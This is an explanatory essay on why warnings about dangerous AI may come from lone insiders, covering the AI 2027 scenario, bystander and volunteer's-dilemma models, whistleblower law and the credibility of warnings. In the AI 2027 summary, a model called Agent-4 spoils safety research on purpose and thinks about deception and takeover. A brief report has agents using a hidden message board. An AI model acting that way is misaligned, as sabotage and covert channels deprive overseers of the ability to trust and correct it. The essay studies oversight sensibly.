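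Outsiders can still have conflicts of interest. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, so it needs their goodwill to continue. People who choose to work at METR are also likely to think that AI might be dangerous. For Anthropic's research, though, they had expected less acceleration than they found, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

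Members of the public have the least information. They typically seem to like AI less than experts do but also to expect less from it, so neither group is simply more alarmed. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of whom had presented work at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel found that the public expected slower progress than experts did.

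Pew conducted its survey before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions in both groups. The experts it surveyed worked in many places besides frontier developers, and they could be optimistic about AI's general effects while worrying seriously about a small chance of disaster.

The public's estimates of the chance of human extinction vary greatly with how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked Americans for the chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. When it showed another group examples of very unlikely events and asked them to answer in odds, the median was about one in 15 million.

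## Why a warning might come from a single employee

*AI 2027* is a fictional account of the near future that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In the story, the public learns about a dangerous AI system because one person gives a document to a newspaper. *AI 2027* describes in detail how a company could reach the point where a public warning depends on one employee, though it is not evidence that this will happen.

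### A leaked memo

By September 2027 in the story, the fictional American developer OpenBrain relies on its newest system, Agent-4, for most of its research. An older model that checks Agent-4's work finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to spoil that research. Probes of Agent-4's internal workings also suggest that it is processing ideas about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks.

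In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", safety researchers circulate a memo asking their company to stop using an AI system called Agent-4 until they understand what is going on. Management is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

In October somebody leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. *AI 2027* doesn't identify the leaker, who could be anyone with access to the memo. The newspaper also reports that Agent-4 did extremely well in tests of its ability to persuade people and to help with biological weapons. The public had never heard of Agent-4 before. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain.

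The worried researchers then present their case to the committee, where less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive. The leak has changed who hears the argument, but nobody knows any more than before whether Agent-4 is working against the company. AI 2027 then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

Few people could leak anything. OpenBrain does not release an earlier model, Agent-2, and only the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen officials know its full capabilities. A defence contract later requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses staff who sympathise with AI safety, partly because it fears they will become whistleblowers. The UK AI Security Institute has a right to see models before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so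 the institute does not see models that the company uses only internally.

Dividing work between teams further reduces the number of employees with grounds for alarm. Suppose three teams each find one odd result, and each result is three times as likely if the model is misaligned as if it is safe. An employee who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the model is misaligned should raise that to about 14% after seeing one result, or to about 59% after seeing all three, if the results are independent. Most of the staff would then be mildly worried, and only the few who had seen all the results would have grounds for alarm. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026, when one team saw agents using a hidden message board in May and the leaders in charge of incidents still didn't know about it in early July.

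The evidence may also be hard to interpret. Anyone can see that a rubber ring has burned a third of the way through, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a model that performs better when researchers add noise is hiding its abilities. Many employees could have access to such a result without realising what it means.

Real AI companies leak much more than this. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people for her Axios report about unreleased models. But telling a reporter that colleagues are worried is easier than handing over a document that a company could trace.

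### Why many can know and nobody speak

Even if a hundred people understand the danger, each may leave the reporting to someone else. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

Suppose that N employees know about a danger and that one report is enough to remove it. Everyone gains b if somebody reports, but anyone who reports loses c, which is smaller than b. Each employee would rather report than let the danger continue, but would prefer that a colleague do it.

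Now suppose that everyone stays silent with the same probability, q. An employee who reports gets b − c. One who stays silent gets b unless all the others stay silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If one option were better, everyone would choose it, and then it would no longer be the better one. The two must therefore be equal, which means that q^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that all N stay silent is

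P(nobody reports) = q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table gives the results when reporting costs half as much as it gains.

| People who know | Chance that any one of them reports | Nobody reports | Exactly one reports | Two or more report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% | 35% | 15% |

In this model, telling more people about a danger makes a warning less likely. When a warning does come from a group of ten or a hundred people, there is a 69% chance that only one of them gave it.

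In Diekmann's model, the employees are sure of the danger, know that the others know, have the same amount to lose by speaking, and decide without talking to each other. Real colleagues talk, and they can share the risk by signing a letter together. Someone who has already resigned also has less to lose than someone whose visa depends on the job, and a large group is more likely to include someone who can speak without losing much.

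*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, whereas the theory predicts that it rises. The 50% in the table is therefore probably too pessimistic for a large company, although each employee may still feel little pressure to be the one who speaks up.

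In the model, reducing what an employee loses by reporting has a much larger effect than changing the number of people who know. If that loss falls from half of the benefit to a tenth, the chance that all hundred stay silent drops from nearly 50% to about 10%. The chance that a report leads to action also matters. If the loss is half of the possible benefit, and a lone report has less than an even chance of leading to action, an employee can expect to lose more than they gain by reporting, even if they are certain that no colleague will report.

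### The smoke-filled room

People are often unsure whether there is a danger, and then they look at how others are reacting. Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent.

Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. The researchers put ten other students in a room with two assistants told to ignore the smoke, and only one of the ten reported it. In eight groups of three students with no assistants, somebody reported the smoke in only three groups. If each student in these groups had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

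Most of those who did nothing said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. Some thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had taken the others' calm as a sign that all was well.

The samples are small, and strangers in a waiting room differ from colleagues who have worked together for years. But an engineer who is uneasy about a test result and sees senior people carry on as usual may well assume that they know something reassuring.

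Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. An alarm is still useful because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expected no such signal before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. He thought experts would keep disagreeing until very late, and anyone who acted early would risk embarrassment.

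Katja Grace's reply, *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), agrees that fear of looking foolish can hold a group back, but doubts that groups usually need an alarm to get past it. It argues that people have acted on many slow and disputed dangers without one, and that there are other ways to make concern respectable.

The events of 2026 fit Grace's view somewhat better. No single event settled the argument about AI, yet after a summer of incidents the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly supported pacing the development of frontier models. Yudkowsky could answer that this was late and that the companies kept building. The first employee to speak usually suffers the most for it, while a colleague who speaks second can at least point to the first.

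### What speaking can cost

Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

Kokotajlo had resigned that April and refused to sign. His refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said this was about 85% of his family's wealth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he had no particular secret he wanted to publish.

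OpenAI backed down within days of the press coverage. It released most former staff from the promise and removed it from its standard exit documents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. He also said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, which, if true, means that the threat alone had been enough to keep people quiet.

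On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to allow open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

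Dismissal is harder to deal with than a contract because employers can usually give another reason for it. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denies the discrimination. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, it is almost impossible to prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and the employees who remain can see that.

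The AI industry is too young to have many whistleblowing cases, so researchers have looked at other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from lists of well-known ones. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The table gives ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear.

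| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motives | 87% or more |
| A grudge among the motives | 33% or more |
| Hope of money among the motives | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

At least nine in ten of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and about 80% of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half of the 30 first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Four received death threats. They had to overcome social pressure and doubt that anyone would act about as often as fear of retaliation.

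We probably can't infer much about whistleblowers in general from the low figure for anonymity, because Beri and Baker sampled from lists of famous whistleblowers, and people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. They also acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose warnings got through. It can't show how many employees knew something and kept quiet, or whether those employees had weaker consciences or greater financial obligations. Beri and Baker looked for evidence about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found little they could use.

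If strong moral motives lead people to count preventing harm to strangers as part of what they gain by reporting, b in Diekmann's model becomes much larger and silence less likely. But careers in AI can be exceptionally well paid, which raises c, what an employee loses by reporting. As a sign of what some researchers might give up, Beri and Baker cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

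At least 90% of these whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported. An AI employee who has seen one odd result out of three is in a weaker position but risks their career just as much.

### The case for confidentiality

Employers have good reasons to keep much of this information secret. A frontier developer may spend a fortune discovering a training method that an employee could explain to a competitor in one conversation. *AI 2027* describes such secrets as simple enough to pass on by word of mouth, and in its story a spy at OpenBrain does so.

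Security is a stronger reason. In the same story, China steals Agent-2 with the help of an employee's access to the servers. Rules that limit who can see what and make staff afraid to copy files protect the company's profits, but they also protect the public against this kind of theft.

Some details are dangerous in themselves. An employee might want to show what a model wrote to prove that it can help someone make a biological weapon, or describe how to get round a monitor to prove that the monitor doesn't work. A journalist can leave such details out, but may not recognise all of them.

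Companies also need employees to write down half-formed worries. If researchers think any draft memo might appear in a newspaper, they may stop writing them down, and managers would then learn less about possible dangers.

These arguments justify keeping particular information secret, but they do little to justify OpenAI's former ban on criticism, which applied even to opinions based on public facts. They are also weak arguments against confidential reports to a regulator who can keep a secret. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. The dispute is mainly about what an employee may do after the confidential routes have failed.

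### Whom the law protects

California passed the first American law written for this situation. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A US federal bill would go further than California's law in some respects.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
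|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power to act |
| EU directive | Current and former workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
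| Federal US bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security failures, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial danger | The federal government, including Congress, or a manager |

SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against the employees it covers for making a protected report, and from having any rule that prevents such a report. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give those who do monthly updates on the investigation.

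Critics of the law object mostly to how few people it covers. Earlier drafts included contractors and unpaid advisers, but legislators removed them in late amendments. The security staff who found the message board on 27 June would probably qualify. A researcher who noticed the same behaviour while training a model might not, because handling risk isn't part of that person's job. California's older labour law protects more employees, but mainly when they report that somebody has broken a law.

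The EU protects more kinds of people and, unlike California, sometimes protects those who go to the press. To be protected when they do, they must usually have reported the breach first and seen no proper action, or have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened a secure channel where insiders can report anonymously. An employee in San Francisco can use it, but would find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer. The AI Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not cover one that a company keeps for itself.

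Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the leaker in *AI 2027*, who went to a newspaper. If the same person had taken the memo to California's attorney general, protection would depend on whether a few suspicious test results amount to a "specific and substantial" danger. No court appears to have decided what that phrase requires of an employee at an AI company.

### Dangers that break no law

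Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a broken rule. An employee of an AI company may be convinced that a model is dangerous but unable to name any rule the company has broken. In many places, a developer would break no law if it trained a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, kept it on its own servers and told nobody. The "Right to Warn" signatories made the same complaint in 2024, when many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

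SB 53 partly closes this gap, because an employee can report a danger without alleging a breach. But the danger has to be a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that breaks into a small company's servers and copies its customer data may fall well short of that, even if it is a sign that more serious incidents will follow.

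The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a violation if the company ignores its own thresholds. This requirement doesn't help an employee report a danger that the framework leaves out.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan federal bill led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, addresses the gap more directly. It would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law and would only need to act in good faith, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. This matters for AI because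 the evidence may be ambiguous and an honest employee may be wrong.

The bill offers whistleblowers no money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays them between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with higher percentages. But such rewards would do least for employees whose company has done nothing that a regulator can penalise, because there would be no penalty to share.

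Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support of the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

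They would do so in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers and, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, considerable interest in investigating technology companies. Whistleblower protection could also pass as part of a larger bill, such as the American Leadership in AI Act. This package of more than 20 earlier proposals includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

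Laws about the models themselves might help employees as much as laws about whistleblowing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would set up a federal regulator to test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. If one became law, an employee who knew the company had hidden a bad test result from the regulator would probably have a violation to report, though an employee with three odd results and a 59% suspicion might still have no violation to report.

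## Why a single insider is hard to believe

An employee who decides to speak still has to persuade people who haven't seen the evidence. Those people know that a big company has thousands of staff, one of whom might call a safe system dangerous. A simple probability model shows how little they can learn from one warning.

### One warning from 2,000 people

Suppose a company with 2,000 technical staff has built a new model. Each of them has a 0.5% chance of warning the public if the model is dangerous, and a 0.1% chance if it is safe, perhaps after misreading a result. They decide independently, and the public initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

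The expected number of warnings is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 if the model is safe and 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 if it is dangerous. When many people each have a small chance of doing something, the number who do it closely follows a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, the chance of exactly k warnings is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The chance of no warning at all is e^(−λ). For the safe model this is e^(−2), or about 14%, so there is an 86% chance that at least one employee will warn the public about a model that is perfectly safe. For the dangerous model, a warning is almost certain. By Bayes' theorem,

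P(dangerous, given at least one warning) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.86) ≈ 11%.

The chance of five or more warnings is one minus the combined chance of zero to four. For the safe model, that combined chance is e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 7e^(−2), or 94.7%, which leaves a 5.3% chance of five or more. The same calculation gives 97% for the dangerous model.

| Number of warnings | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is dangerous | Chance of danger after hearing them |
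|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 86% | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| At least 2 | 59% | Over 99.9% | 16% |
| At least 3 | 32% | 99.7% | 26% |
| At least 5 | 5.3% | 97% | 67% |

Each employee is five times as likely to speak out if the model is dangerous, yet one warning barely changes the probability that it is, because so many employees could have given a false warning. If only the 20 people who ran the relevant tests could have spoken out, a warning from one of them would raise that probability from 10% to 35%. Knowing which team a whistleblower worked in therefore helps, even if the person's name stays secret.

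The last row covers every number from five upwards. If we knew that exactly five employees had spoken and that nobody else ever would, our estimate should stay at about 10%, since five is more than we would expect from a safe model but fewer than from a dangerous one. Exactly seven would raise the estimate to 74%. Exactly one would lower it to about one in 5,000, because the other 1,999 employees would have kept quiet. We shouldn't take the one-in-5,000 figure seriously for a real company, where most of the silent staff may know nothing about the danger or be afraid to mention it.

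Nobody has measured the two rates, and they depend on how risky it is to speak out. If fear cut both to a tenth, a single warning would raise the probability that the model is dangerous to 28%, but there would be a 37% chance that nobody warned about a dangerous model. Better legal protection could therefore make a lone warning less informative while making it less likely that nobody speaks out.

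Whistleblowers' complaints inside ordinary companies often turn out to be true. *Whistle‐blowing to internal auditors* describes a survey of 129 chief internal auditors at American manufacturers. In the previous two years, 71% of the auditors had received complaints from whistleblowers, and 65% of those complaints proved true. But such a complaint will often concern something that has already happened, such as a false invoice, which an auditor can look up. An employee who warns that a model could cause a disaster is partly making a prediction.

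### When colleagues warn together

The 67% in the table depends on employees deciding separately. Suppose instead that the 2,000 staff belong to 400 groups of five friends, and that each group either speaks together or stays silent. Each person's chance of speaking is unchanged, but the expected number of groups that speak is 0.4 if the model is safe and 2 if it is dangerous. Five warnings from one group raise the probability of danger to only 23%.

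Real colleagues fall somewhere in between. Statisticians who survey people in clusters, such as families or school classes, have a formula for how many independent people a cluster is worth. If n people's opinions have a correlation of r, they count for roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With a correlation of 0.5, 13 people count for about 1.9 independent people, and no number of people can count for more than two. This is only a rough guide to warnings, but it explains why a long list of signatures from one team may add little to the first few. It would be much better evidence if two engineers in different departments reached the same conclusion from different tests without discussing it.

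Signing a joint letter is also easier than giving a warning alone, so more of the signatures are likely to be false alarms. Readers would need to know how many people the organisers had asked, because 13 signatures from 15 people would be much stronger evidence than 13 from 2,000.

Even when two colleagues have all the same evidence, one can confirm the other's account of the facts. If an employee describes a test result and a colleague who was in the room confirms it, the public has better reason to believe that the result exists, but no more reason to accept the employee's interpretation of it.

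### Talk and sacrifice

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry some information, but less the more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

Suppose the danger from a model is equally likely to be at any level between 0 and 1. An employee knows the level and wants the public to respond as if it were 0.1 higher. The employee can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the public believed it, the employee would add 0.1. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the most informative credible report is one of two messages, "low" for a danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The public responds to each message with the average danger in its range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At exactly 0.3, the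 employee wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so gains nothing by misleading the public. If the employee wanted to add 0.25 or more, the public could learn nothing from any message.

A company that wants the public to be less cautious is also hard to believe when it says a system is safe. If an employee calls the system dangerous, the company calls it safe, and neither offers anything else, listeners may learn little from either.

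An insider can be more believable by accepting a financial loss in order to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he was prepared to give up nearly $2 million. Few people would do that to support something they didn't believe, so this kind of costly signal is good evidence of sincerity.

Sincere people can still be wrong. Suppose half of the false warnings in the model with 2,000 staff come from people who don't believe what they are saying and would say it whether or not the system was dangerous. If having to make a sacrifice deterred all of them and nobody else, a single warning would raise the probability of danger to 15% instead of 11%. The remaining false warnings would be honest mistakes. Blake Lemoine lost his job at Google after saying in 2022 that one of its chatbots was sentient, and few experts agreed with him. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is likewise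 much stronger evidence that he meant his warning than that he was right.

Sacrifices are also hard to compare between people. An engineer with a better offer from a competitor may lose nothing by resigning, and an employee who stays and keeps their shares may be just as sincere as one who resigns.

### Evidence that others can check

A document, a test record or a log of what an agent did can persuade even people who don't trust the insider. But confidentiality and security rules often stop the insider from showing it to them.

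Most people couldn't judge an insider's logs if they saw them. Even the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents to read the records. Logs are also only text, which anyone can now fake convincingly, so someone has to compare them with the company's own records to establish that they are genuine.

A company can usually check and publish the evidence, so people may infer something from its silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out when that inference is justified. Suppose ten companies run the same test and each gets a different result, from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous). They can keep their results secret but can't lie about them. If all ten keep quiet, the public assumes each has the average result, 5.5, so the companies with results from 1 to 5 do better by publishing. The average for those still silent is then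 8, so companies 6 and 7 have reason to publish too. Companies 8 and 9 follow in turn, and the public can work out that the remaining company got a 10.

This reasoning only works if the public knows that the company has a result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, a perfect test would reveal it, and the company publishes the result only if it is good. If the public knows that the company ran the test, its silence proves that the model is dangerous. If there is only a 50% chance that it ran the test, silence raises the probability of danger from 10% to 18%.

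The public must also be sure that the company would have published good news. Suppose the company certainly ran the test but keeps half of its good results secret to avoid helping competitors. If it publishes nothing, the chance of danger is again 18%. AI companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold results, so outsiders can't infer much from a result missing from a system card unless a rule or promise required the company to publish it. An insider can help just by revealing that a particular test took place, because people would then know which results to ask for.

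A specific claim is easier to check than a general one, even without documents. "This company is reckless" is too vague to be marked right or wrong, but a journalist, regulator or former colleague can investigate "The company tested the model for biological risks in March, the model failed, and the April system card will leave this out." If someone makes several such dated claims, people can later count how many were right.

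When a company has published a safety policy, an employee can say which step the company skipped, and anyone who obtains the records can check the claim. This is true even where ignoring the policy is legal, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes it may be.

Scoring a warning later may give a result too late to prevent harm. If people act on the warning and nothing bad happens, they also may not know whether they averted a disaster or were never in danger.

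### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

Harry Markopolos gave American regulators a specific claim they could have checked with a telephone call. He worked for an investment firm in Boston and looked into a rival, the New York fund manager Bernard Madoff, to find out whether Madoff's results were possible. ABC News' *Madoff Whistleblower Slams SEC* reports that he suspected fraud after about five minutes with Madoff's promotional material, because the returns rose in a nearly straight line.

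Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Markopolos sent versions of his complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The 2005 version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In PBS's *SEC Slammed During Madoff Hearing for Ignoring Alleged Ponzi Scheme*, he said the fraud was $3 billion to $7 billion in size in 2000. Senators said it had reached $50 billion by December 2008, when Madoff confessed.

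The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, explained the failure to senators in September 2009, in a hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission’s Failure* (2010). He said the enforcement staff had discounted Markopolos because he wasn't an insider, and had also thought he was after a reward. But Markopolos had offered two explanations for Madoff's results, and he could have received a reward only for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders. He had called that explanation unlikely. He had also told the staff about the limit on rewards himself, in a November 2005 message that the SEC later published as an exhibit.

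The SEC could have checked the claim without trusting him, so his motives hardly mattered. Madoff's customer statements sometimes showed $2 billion in options on days when the independent bodies that track such trades had no record of them. In one examination, SEC staff drafted a letter asking for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In the later investigation, staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a particular date but didn't follow it up. Kotz told the committee that a single call or letter would have exposed the fraud.

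Markopolos was not the only person to complain. The SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, including one from a respected hedge fund manager and one from an anonymous informant. Some of these people had probably noticed the same publicly visible signs, so their complaints weren't fully independent. But nobody at the SEC had collected and counted the complaints. Two of its offices were once examining Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until Madoff told one of the teams.

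*Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, by her lawyers at Morvillo Abramowitz, defends the staff of the 2005 investigation, which Cheung worked on as a branch chief. It says that her team started work at once and took the Ponzi allegation seriously. The team asked colleagues who had recently examined Madoff's firm, and these colleagues replied that they could refute most of the complaint. One said Markopolos didn't know the trades took place in Europe. Madoff's largest client also vouched for him, and Madoff lied under oath. The team had few lawyers and many other cases.

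The lawyers were arguing for their client, but their account is plausible and in some ways more worrying than laziness would be. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that an improper connection with Madoff had influenced the staff's work. Conscientious people relied on an earlier examination, which had itself relied on Madoff's word. An AI company's managers could make the same mistake if they answered an employee's warning by citing a test that depended on the assumption the employee was questioning.

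### Common reasons for dismissing a warning

People often dismiss an AI employee's warning by questioning why the employee gave it. This is reasonable to the extent that they have to take the employee's word. A bad motive makes it more likely that the employee would have spoken even if the model were safe, so the warning is weaker evidence of danger. But the motive doesn't change what a genuine document shows.

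Some people suspect that an insider's warning is marketing, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. This is a fair reason to be wary of vague claims about astonishing abilities. The suspicion is much less plausible when an employee says that a monitor doesn't work or that managers ignored a failed test.

A company may also say that a former employee is bitter about losing the job. But someone with a grudge can still be telling the truth, as some of Beri and Baker's cases show, and the dates can reveal whether the concern came first. At least 67% of their whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. If an employee described the same danger in an internal message before any dispute began, the later dismissal can't have caused the concern and may have resulted from it.

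Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves. Their employers could use this to attack their character, but taking part was also how some of them learned of the wrongdoing.

Ideology is a more serious objection, because it can affect how someone reads the evidence as well as why they speak. An engineer who joined a safety team already convinced that AI would be catastrophic may see deception in a transcript where a colleague sees a bug. The best check is what the person said about earlier models. A warning is much more credible from someone who examined three previous models and found them acceptable than from someone who has condemned every model since 2020.

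An employee who has seen only part of the company may be wrong about the danger. A researcher who finds that a model can escape from one sandbox, for example, may not know about a second barrier outside it. But if that barrier exists, the company should be able to show it to somebody independent. The SEC's examiners thought Markopolos was missing a crucial fact about Europe, but the supposed fact was one of Madoff's lies.

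### Experiments on whistleblowers' credibility

Whistleblowers can protect themselves by staying anonymous, but listeners may then find them less credible. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) reported an experiment in which 83 members of company audit committees judged an allegation of false accounting. Some read that it came through an anonymous channel, and others that it didn't. The paper claimed that committee members found the anonymous allegation less credible and would spend less on investigating it.

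The *Journal of Management Studies* withdrew the paper in 2015, so nobody should rely on its result. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2015), James Hunton had produced the data and, when asked, didn't supply evidence that they were valid. His university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature* counts more than 30 retracted papers by Hunton and various co-authors, and warns that later research may have relied on them.

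An experiment that did not involve Hunton supports part of the claim. Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), in *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, asked 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit to assess reports of false accounting from either a named or an anonymous source. The participants found the anonymous reports less credible. The reports also alleged either that the wrongdoers had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls or that they had got round sound controls. The participants found one of these two kinds of allegation less credible, yet chose to devote more resources to investigating it.

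That second finding is encouraging because it suggests that people will sometimes investigate a claim they doubt. This is sensible when checking takes little effort and the possible harm is large. For example, someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 11% has good reason to make a phone call to check.

No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge warnings from AI employees. Audit executives investigate accusations for a living and can demand the accounts, whereas a newspaper reader can do neither. We can only guess whether it matters most that the employee is named, has given up shares or has provided a document. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving members of the public, journalists and officials the same warning about an AI model and varying those details.

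### Earlier alarms that came to nothing

Some people distrust new warnings about AI because earlier ones seem to have been wrong. In February 2019, for instance, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. OpenAI released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

A record of false alarms is evidence against a new warning, especially if the earlier alarms came from the same person or relied on the same reasoning. One employee's mistake is much weaker evidence against a warning from another employee who has seen a different test. We would also need to know how many of the earlier alarms were false, which people often assume without checking.

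Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined alleged false alarms about health and the environment in a review that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government acted against a danger that didn't exist. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if the authorities had taken regulatory action and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the suspected risk was not there.

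Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, no regulator had acted on the alarm, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or removing one danger would have created another.

The four false alarms were a feared return of a maize disease in 1971, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, and the swine flu campaign of 1976. The swine flu campaign began when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. Officials had good reason to act, because the virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million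 people got the vaccine before it became clear that the epidemic wasn't coming. The vaccinations led to some deaths.

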